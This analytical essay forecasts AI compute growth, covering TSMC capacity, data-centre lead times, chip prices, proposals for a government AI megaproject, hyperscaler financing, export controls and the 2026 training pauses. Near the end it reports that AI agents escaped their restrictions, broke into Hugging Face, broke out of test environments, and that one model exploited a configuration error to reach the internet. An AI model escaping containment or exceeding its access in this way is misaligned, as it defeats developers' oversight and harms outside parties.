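Suppose AI chips use 10% of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, and total capacity grows 25% a year. If their share rises to 60% over four years, total capacity grows 2.4-fold and AI chip production grows 15-fold, nearly doubling each year. Once the share stops rising, AI chip production can grow only as fast as total capacity. Davidson excluded the AI chip market's growth, then about 30% a year, from his average because he suspected it came from displacing other chips.

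In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's sales of chips for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, rose 22% from the previous quarter and made up 68% of its total sales. Sales of smartphone chips rose 10% and made up 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Most of the new capacity was going to AI, but sales of phone chips were still growing.

That can't go on for long, because a category with 68% of sales can increase its share by a factor of at most 1.5. AI chips have somewhat more room, since the category also includes ordinary processors for servers and personal computers. Wei said in October that rising component prices are hurting sales of consumer products (Exame, *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026). Weaker sales of phones, which are outside the category, could free more capacity for AI. A government could use emergency powers to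 put AI chips ahead of other orders, but at first that too would only shift existing capacity.

Packaging capacity can grow faster than fab capacity. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates that TSMC can package more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. New fabs will take longer. TSMC has moved production at its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's report of the October earnings call. If packaging doubles before the fabs are ready, the shortage will move from packaging to wafers.

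### Do bigger projects take longer?

The Epoch AI essay on lead times argues that growth in compute will slow as projects get bigger. Investors don't know how much AI will earn, so they would rather increase spending tenfold at a time, checking the revenue before each new increase, than spend a thousand times as much at once. Each larger stage also depends on a slower part of the supply chain. A laboratory with less than $30 million to spend can rent chips straight away. At $3 billion it needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $300 billion it needs new fabs, which take four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results.

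A delay of fixed length would postpone growth without slowing it, so the argument depends on delays getting longer. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

Lead times grow by an average of about a year for each tenfold increase in investment, but the increases are very uneven. As investment rises from $30 million to $30 billion, lead times go from nothing to a little over two years, or about eight months per tenfold increase. Going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds at least two more years, because it requires new fabs. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be half as large as it estimated.

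The best-known counterexample is Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s that xAI built in 122 days in 2024. A project of that size typically took one to two years. But TSMC made one to two million H100s that year, so Colossus needed only 5 to 10% of them. The project showed how fast a determined buyer can put chips to work, but not whether chip production can grow that fast.

Later and much larger data centres are better evidence. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. An Amazon site in Indiana, used by Anthropic, had 470,000 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected Colossus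 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Better chips account for part of this growth, since the record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

By the essay's estimate, an elevenfold increase in 22 months should have added about a year to lead times. But Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The essay's forecast completion date for Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, one of its examples of a slow project, was late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's later list of sites puts Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

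Even so, Hyperion would fall short of the trend, since doubling every seven months would take the record to about 5 million by that date. No other site on the list is planned to be bigger by then, though a company that started building late in 2026 might just manage a larger one. Local politics could also lengthen the wait. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans one of its sites, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

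Investors have also learned whether AI can earn money sooner than the argument assumes. They didn't need to wait for the next generation of data centres, because Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on chips that were already running. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. So spending sped up in the first year after the essay, although some of the extra money went on higher prices. One year can't refute a forecast that runs to 2035, particularly if the largest delays come with the new fabs.

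### When supply can't keep up, prices rise

Spending is price multiplied by quantity. If spending on chips doubles but factories can deliver only 30% more of them, the average price rises by 54% (2 ÷ 1.3 = 1.54). Anyone who uses spending to measure growth in the number of chips would therefore overestimate it.

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Rents would normally fall, because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year and older chips have to compete with newer ones. The chip shortage therefore left rents more than 30% higher than they would otherwise have been.

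At the new price, a fixed budget buys 23% fewer chip-hours. If OpenAI had to pay 30% more for all its computing, tripling its spending would buy only about 2.3 times as much computing. The real effect is probably smaller, because contracts signed before the increase would protect OpenAI from part of it.

Higher prices also change who gets the chips, because a lab that wants chips other users would otherwise use has to outbid them. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium to rent Colossus 1.

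TSMC's own prices have moved less. According to Tom's Hardware, it is considering raising prices by up to 20% for CoWoS packaging and 5 to 10% for advanced wafers, though TSMC has not confirmed the packaging increase. Customers that want more than their original allocation may have to pay extra, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%. Demand is still well above supply, so such small increases suggest that TSMC mostly divides its capacity among customers instead of selling it to the highest bidder. Much of the profit from the shortage then goes to companies further along the chain, such as Nvidia and companies that rent out chips.

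High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but manufacturers do so cautiously. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, and it reportedly stopped haggling over prices so that it would get machines on time. Yet when it raised its sales forecast in October, it left its 2026 capital spending at $60–64 billion. Wallstreetcn reports that analysts expect an average of about $75 billion in 2027, a rise of about a fifth. By comparison, the four largest cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by more than 70% in 2026.

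TSMC has good reason to be careful about adding capacity, because a fab takes many years to earn back its cost and the boom may not last that long. If the new capacity arrives after demand has levelled off, chip prices will fall, and buyers' computing power will keep growing for a while even if their budgets stay flat.

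## How far would a government megaproject move the trend?

Unlike other buyers of chips, a government can spend without hoping for a profit, push its own orders to the front of the queue and make rival companies work together. If any customer could move AI investment and compute far off their trend, it would probably be a state that pursued AI the way states once pursued the atomic bomb or the Moon landing.

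### Who has proposed a state project, and who expects one

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations, and the Commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. The Commission did not say how Congress should invest the money.

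Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and predicted such a project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the US government will ignore AI's importance until the evidence is overwhelming, and will then act all at once. He expected AI to earn the big technology companies over $100 billion a year by about 2026. He expected the first frightening demonstrations around the same time, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. Scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AI far beyond human ability was close. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a national project would be running by 2027 or 2028.

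This is Davidson's wake-up led by a government, and it predicts a sudden jump rather than steady growth. Aschenbrenner's main precedent is Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. This supports his claim that governments can change their minds quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how fast they can build, because much of the money went out as payments to households and firms, which a treasury can send in weeks. A frightened government might also restrict AI instead of racing to build it.

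### Epoch's estimate, step by step

The most detailed estimate of what a project could achieve comes from Epoch AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) consider a US government project that pools private companies' AI chips and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. They assume plenty of money and political support, and ask what physical limits would allow. They estimate that the project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. They put this about two years ahead of the existing trend.

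At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. The first version of the calculation takes the larger figure and spends it every year for three years:

1. Hardware gets 80% of the money, or $195 billion a year.
2. An H100 provides 2.2×10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, which works out at about $45,000 a chip including its share of the server.
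3. Hardware improves by 30% a year, so three years of purchases buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year alone. The total is equal to 17 million H100s.
4. All of them work on one training run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles that speed, they perform 1.2×10²⁹ operations.

A second version starts from the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the country at $99 billion and projected from Nvidia's revenue that companies would add about $230 billion a year. That comes to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform 3×10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the assumptions in step 4, however, 27 million chips would perform only 1.9×10²⁹. The discrepancy matters little because 1.9×10²⁹ is almost exactly their headline number.

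If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach 1.6×10²⁸ operations at the end of 2027, and the project would be 1.8 years ahead of the trend. With fivefold growth, the project would be only 1.2 years ahead.

The electricity estimate has a more serious problem. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They argue that this would be manageable even at a single site, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to get the equipment sooner.

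But 7.4 gigawatts is only 274 watts for each H100-equivalent, and OpenAI's chips used about 1,100 watts each at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from roughly 1,400 watts, including cooling, and assumes that efficiency improves by 40% a year. Three years of that would divide the power by 2.7, but reaching 274 watts requires dividing it by 5.1. The estimate also assumes 40% utilisation, which seems to have reduced the power in proportion. A chip that achieves 40% of its theoretical speed still draws most of its full power, since it spends much of the time waiting for data. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts.

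The 18.5 gigawatts of new gas plants would cover less than half of the demand. Expanding the data-centre site at Abilene, Texas, to hold the whole project would take about 10% of the state's generating capacity, rather than the 2% originally estimated. A government could spread the chips over several sites, but its engineers would then have to coordinate one training run across long distances, a problem the single-site calculation was meant to avoid.

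Berg and Ho themselves raise another difficulty, the time needed for testing. Developers usually make smaller runs first to find problems at each scale, and GPT-4.5 still took longer and needed far more work than expected. The project would have to increase training compute by nearly three orders of magnitude. If it made one test run at each factor of ten, it would need two before the final run. At 100 days each, those tests would take more than six months, not counting time to study the results and fix problems, and more money would not shorten them much.

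### How much of the gain comes from pooling

The second version of the calculation adds no money and uses the chips that companies were expected to buy without a government project. Berg and Ho note that even the Apollo-sized budget is in line with that trend. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from how the project would use the chips.

The full project would be about 13 times as large as the largest run would otherwise be on the fourfold trend. Pooling explains part of that gap. By their estimate, putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would make the largest run 4 to 5 times as large, which is about a year of growth, if that run kept taking the same fraction of its owner's chips as before. The remaining factor of about 3 presumably comes from the 8-bit arithmetic and from giving every chip to a single run for 100 days, which no company with customers would do.

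Pooling has probably become a little less powerful since then. On the estimates given earlier, the five developers with the most computing power had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone had 1.74 million. Merging all five would give 3.5 times what OpenAI had, equal to 9 to 11 months of growth in training compute. Taking over the chips of cloud customers and smaller companies would add more. As computing power becomes concentrated in fewer companies, a government would gain less by forcing a merger. If two companies each had 40% of the world's chips, merging them would only double what either had, a gain of about half a year.

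Putting chips under one owner is also easier than getting them to work together on one training run. Even within OpenAI, most chips probably couldn't do that in 2024. A government that took control of six million chips in dozens of buildings could immediately decide what each one worked on, but it would need new networks or new training methods before most of them could train the same model.

Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan, the crisis most likely to prompt a national project, might also stop Nvidia from supplying it, since TSMC makes Nvidia's processors mainly in Taiwan. New purchases would then largely stop, but chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the five developers had used all their end-of-2025 chips for one run, with the speed and length assumed above, it could have reached about 4×10²⁸ operations, or 85 times Grok 4's training compute. A blockade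 of Taiwan would therefore prevent most of the long-term growth in compute but barely reduce the possible jump from pooling existing chips.

### What an Apollo-sized budget would add now

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capex in 2026, or about 2.4% of US GDP, three times NASA's share at its peak during Apollo. This comparison overstates AI spending, because capex covers more than AI and the companies spend some of it abroad. The hardware part of an Apollo-sized budget is $195 billion a year, almost the same as the $196 billion the world spent on AI chips in 2025.

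Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, illustrates how ordinary such sums have become. It is privately funded, though people sometimes call it a government project. Its backers announced it at the White House in January 2025 and said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year for one company's data centres, about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak.

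An Apollo-sized programme today would therefore only add to what companies already spend. If world spending on AI chips grows 1.6-fold again in 2026, to $314 billion, a government that added $195 billion would raise the total by 62%. If factories could deliver 62% more chips, the world's compute stock would grow in a year from 16 million H100-equivalents to 68 million, instead of tripling to 48 million. That would put it a little under four months ahead of trend.

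If factories could deliver no extra chips in that first year, the same money would raise the average price by 62% and add nothing to the world's computing power. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out price effects. The actual outcome would fall between these cases, and the TSMC shortages described in the last section suggest that at first it would be closer to the one with no extra chips. The government could use emergency powers to avoid the higher price, but taking chips from other buyers' orders is another form of pooling.

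The forecast of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 still holds up surprisingly well, because the number of chips has grown faster than expected. It assumed 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Dean's forecast, which was nearly right for 2025, is 100 million worldwide at the end of 2027. If half of those are in the United States, they could perform 3.5×10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which would be 1.6 to 2.2 years ahead of the trend from Grok 4. The case that Washington would need an Apollo-sized budget is weaker now, because companies are already buying the chips and the government would mainly need the authority to take them over.

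### How fast the money rose in the 1940s and 1960s

For a forecaster, the timing of the two historical projects is at least as useful as their size. The Manhattan Project started very slowly. In 1939, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and the government set up a committee. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. A British report concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored it for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

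Spending then rose to a peak rate of 0.4% of GDP, or about $0.9 billion a year based on 1944 US GDP of a little over $220 billion. That was some 150,000 times Fermi's grant, and nearly all of the increase came in under three years. Someone extending the 1939 to 1941 trend in government spending on atomic research would have underestimated the peak by several orders of magnitude.

Apollo changed the slope of spending for five years, whereas the Manhattan Project was a step. NASA was already a large agency when President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in 1961. It spent about $0.7 billion that budget year and $5.9 billion in 1966, the peak. Spending therefore rose eightfold in five years, or about 1.5-fold a year, and doubled in the fastest year. The budget fell after 1966.

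The five largest cloud companies have increased their capex by 72% a year since mid-2023, which is faster than NASA's average in those five years. A second Apollo would therefore not increase spending faster than the private sector already has. A second Manhattan Project might, but the government of 1941 could multiply spending on the bomb thousands of times over only because hardly anyone had spent anything on it. Companies already spend more than 2% of GDP on AI, so nobody can multiply that spending by even a hundred.

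A government could multiply AI spending by a smaller factor. The trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner describes, or a repeat of the Covid appropriations at 10% of GDP (about $3 trillion), would be roughly four times the cloud companies' capex for 2026. Chip factories would need years to catch up with spending on that scale.

### What governments had done by late 2026

In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its requirements are more modest. The Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents. The department had 90 days to list available computing resources and 270 days to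 try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The work depends on "available appropriations", so the order provides no new money.

Genesis mostly pools the government's own computing. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform "connecting" supercomputers, laboratories and datasets. The order provides for partnerships with companies but does not give the government control of their chips.

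Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have contributed voluntarily to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). By November the contributions totaled $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if all of that were computing at $2 per H100-hour, it would pay for about 143,000 H100s for one year, less than 1% of the chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025. The real amount must be smaller, since the contributions include software and access to models. The computing credits also move existing chips from one use to another.

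About 15 federal agencies have committed a further $5 billion or more. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft offers at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that "we're limited". *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes how he has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. Agencies and industry together have promised about $7.5 billion. A project that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would spend $122 billion in a single year, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

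The clearest addition of new chips is a pair of supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, that the Department of Energy announced shortly before the Genesis order. According to *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Equinox, due in 2026, will have 10,000. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the two machines together would equal roughly 250,000 H100s. That would be very large for scientific computing, but about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

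### A task force in place of a project

The closest thing so far to Aschenbrenner's frightening demonstration came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other incidents and public warnings from researchers followed. On 4 October Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton wants the United States to stay ahead because "the risk of not being first is high," according to the Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

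The Commission's proposal rests on the same reasoning, but the Force has no comparable task. It is a panel of officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory.

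The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its leaders will set up a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents, and that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. None of these measures adds or pools computing power.

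The first alarming incidents produced an advisory panel, whose report is due in February 2027. This counts against the idea that one shocking demonstration is enough to release trillions of dollars. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who gave the project until 2028 and expected the government to be late and clumsy. In 1939 the first response to Einstein's letter was also a committee, and 28 months passed before the full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb began.

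Europe and China have put more emphasis on building. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, to be built with private partners. Five of them with Blackwell-class chips would have the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s, about what Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, begun in 2022, steers new data centres to eight hub regions and links them so that users in crowded eastern cities can use machines in the west. The programme adds computing power and pools it, though linking data centres to serve many separate users is much easier than using them to train one model.

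| Programme | Adds computing power | Pools computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | little | yes, mainly federal machines and donated credits |
| Solstice and Equinox | yes, roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents planned | no |
| Super Intelligence Force | no | no |
| European gigafactories | yes, if completed | no |
| Eastern Data, Western Computing | yes | partly, for many separate users |

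Most of the acceleration in Epoch's estimate comes from bringing the leading companies' chips under one authority and using them for a single training run, which none of these programmes does. A government could order that without a large appropriation or a new factory, so forecasters would probably get little warning from budgets or chip sales. They would do better to watch for emergency orders and forced mergers.

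## Can the inputs also fall or stall suddenly?

Investment and compute could fall suddenly if investors withdraw money as quickly as they supplied it, if governments restrict chips or data centres, or if developers choose to stop training. There were signs of all three in 2026: lenders became more selective, governments blocked some chips and data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training. The world's stock of working AI chips still grew throughout the year.

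### When spending overtakes cash flow

The big cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. What remains after capex is free cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five hyperscalers' filings from mid-2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow was growing 23% a year and cash capex 70%, so the two would meet around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment commentary site, puts the crossing a quarter earlier. For individual companies, the trends and the results compare as follows:

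| Company | When capex would overtake cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already had by June 2026 | negative |
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | −$42.4 billion over the year to September |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, −$9.1 billion in the third |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | negative in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | positive in the third quarter |

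Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026), and Amazon's from *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (Financial Express, 2026). Alphabet went negative three quarters ahead of the trend and Meta a year ahead. But single quarters are noisy. Alphabet's third quarter, for example, included a European fine and an inventory of its own AI chips (TPUs) that it meant to sell.

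By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $151 billion three months earlier and $209 billion a year earlier. Another $89 billion fall like the latest one would make it negative.

The companies have filled the gap with other people's money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. The five hyperscalers had sold more than $370 billion of bonds by 4 November, about a fifth of all borrowing by financially sound American companies in 2026, as The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports. In July Goldman Sachs had expected about $250 billion for the whole year. (Counts vary a lot. LaC News24 (2026) gives $218 billion for the first nine months.)

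Investors have become less eager to buy hyperscalers' bonds. Channel NewsAsia's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that investors ordered nearly five times as many of these bonds as were on sale in February, but less than twice as many in July. Borrowing costs have changed much less. On bonds of five to seven years, the extra interest that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay over risk-free rates rose from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. On $370 billion of debt, another 0.1 percentage points costs $370 million a year, which is tiny compared with their capex.

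Oracle is in a weaker position. It had $125 billion of borrowings at the end of August and depends heavily on one customer, OpenAI, which loses money. In October the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default reached a record $325,000. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, an insurer breaks even at that price when the chance of default is about 5% a year. (The true chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for taking the risk.)

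On 28 October Oracle said its capex would peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, the second of which ends in May 2028, and decline the year after. It also promised to raise at most $20 billion more in outside funding through 2030. Its shares rose more than 8%, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. The next day Alphabet's shares fell 12%, their worst day ever, just after the company confirmed that its capex would increase significantly in 2027. Disappointing advertising sales contributed to that fall, but shareholders had started to reward restraint. Oracle's plan is still gradual, with nearly two more years of very high spending before any decline.

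### What would happen if lenders stopped?

A closed bond market would by itself slow the growth of hyperscaler spending without reversing it. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers will have capex of up to $1,163 billion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. That implies operating cash flow of roughly $1 trillion. Without borrowing, the companies could still spend more than the $720–777 billion expected for 2026 if they put all their cash into capex instead of dividends and share buybacks.

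Two things could make the outcome of a lending halt worse. Microsoft's surplus isn't available to cover Oracle's spending, so the weakest companies would have to cut hard. Cash flow would also be falling if lenders had stopped because AI revenue disappointed them, which is the most likely reason. Investment could fall more suddenly if managers themselves stopped believing in it, as happened on a small scale when AWS and Meta cut capex in 2023.

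Cloud companies have little reason to cut AI spending yet, because demand is still growing fast. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and it had signed contracts for another $561 billion. Alphabet expects to collect more than 55% of that within two years, or at least $309 billion, compared with $246 billion from two years of sales at the present pace. Amazon's AWS grew 39%, its fastest in nearly five years. But the contracted revenue depends on customers being able to pay. Oracle had $638 billion in contracts in June, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*, and OpenAI accounts for hundreds of billions of that.

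The best evidence that money is still available comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly that much:

- $34.5 billion buys TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom backs $30 billion of this debt. Most of the backed part pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.
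- $15.2 billion builds five data centres. Google covers part of the loss if the company renting them for Anthropic stops paying.

By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, which seems right for the next year or so. But most of these lenders are trusting Broadcom and Google at least as much as Anthropic, and Google's parent now spends more than it brings in. If AI revenue fell, the borrowers and the companies backing them would get into financial trouble at the same time.

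These deals also slow any fall in spending. Lenders are paying out the TPU loans in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027, so the loans will keep funding chip purchases for months even if nobody agrees to a new one. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 capex.

### How earlier booms ended

British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s. Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it passed £40 million, about 7% of national income. It could keep rising because shareholders had paid only part of the price of their shares, and companies could still demand the rest. Spending fell by about three quarters by the early 1850s, and promoters abandoned roughly a third of the mileage that Parliament had approved. The network still grew, from about 4,000 miles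 in 1847 to more than 6,000 in 1850, because builders finished much of what they had started.

American telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and they cut their capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002 with more than $20 billion of assets on its books, and a buyer paid $250 million for a majority of the reorganised company. The cables remained in place, and their new owners had paid so little for them that they could sell capacity cheaply and still make money.

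In both cases the flow of new investment collapsed while the installed stock survived. AI chips would behave the same way at first. Suppose the compute stock triples from 16 million H100-equivalents to 48 million during 2026, and additions then halve every year, a far steeper fall than in telecoms:

| End of year | New chips (million H100-equivalents) | Stock | Growth in stock | Stock if it kept tripling |
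|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 48 | ×3 | 48 |
| 2027 | 16 | 64 | ×1.33 | 144 |
| 2028 | 8 | 72 | ×1.13 | 432 |

After two years of collapsed spending, the stock of compute is one-sixth of what the trend predicted, or 1.6 years behind, but still 50% larger than when the bust began. A crash in spending therefore makes chip sales drop suddenly but only slows the growth of the stock.

The chips would also keep running if their owner went bankrupt. An hour's electricity for an H100-equivalent costs 11 cents, assuming 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and the 1,100 watts that OpenAI's data centres used per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so rents could fall 90% and a new owner would still cover the power bill, though not the price of the chip. A well-funded laboratory could even use a bust to gather other people's chips cheaply for a bigger training run.

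Chips don't last as long as fibre, though. Alphabet expects to use its servers for about six years, so a bust that lasted into the early 2030s would shrink the stock of chips.

### Export controls and data-centre bans

A restriction can work much faster than a shortage of money. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions that met the rules, Washington banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter. It wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders, and in the following quarter it sold none to customers based in China. That is about as close to a vertical drop as any AI input has come. (Washington relaxed the rule within months, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies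 from buying the chip.)

The longer-run effect is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The controls are one likely reason, since separate rules keep the best chip-making machines out of China. But other differences between the two industries could also contribute to the gap, and a single site doesn't show how much computing power China has overall.

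Smuggled chips also reach China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 70,000 H100s at about $45,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected for July 2026, those 70,000 chips would have nearly as much computing power as the whole Horinger site. That is a large gain for a Chinese laboratory but less than half a percent of the world's stock. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad over the internet. LaC News24 cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia has asked data-centre customers to keep at least 51% of their services for users outside China, but only under future contracts.

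Export controls have probably made little difference to the world's total number of AI chips. While TSMC's factories are full, it can use the capacity that can't serve China for other customers. A country can therefore suddenly lose much of its chip supply without a visible drop in total world compute.

Limits on construction take longer to have an effect. Texas paused approvals for data centres in August 2026. Existing data centres keep running during a pause, and new ones take one to two years to build, so a few months without approvals would mean fewer openings in 2027 and 2028. Developers can reduce that shortfall by building in other states, unless those states also pause approvals. The Standard reports that the Democrats' win in the November midterm elections has made investors worry about a slower build-out.

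### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic began after their AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success.

| Developer | When | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | from July | use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet |
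| OpenAI | two weeks, announced in August | RL on the latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI | until 28 August | its largest planned RL run |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | RL and internal use of its frontier models |
| Anthropic | several weeks, to late August | outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and higher-risk RL |
| Anthropic | more than a month, dates not given | pre-training of a new base model |
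| Anthropic | at least six weeks, reported 1 December | training of its latest model |

In August, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold over cyber risks while smaller runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date the hold ended. The September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

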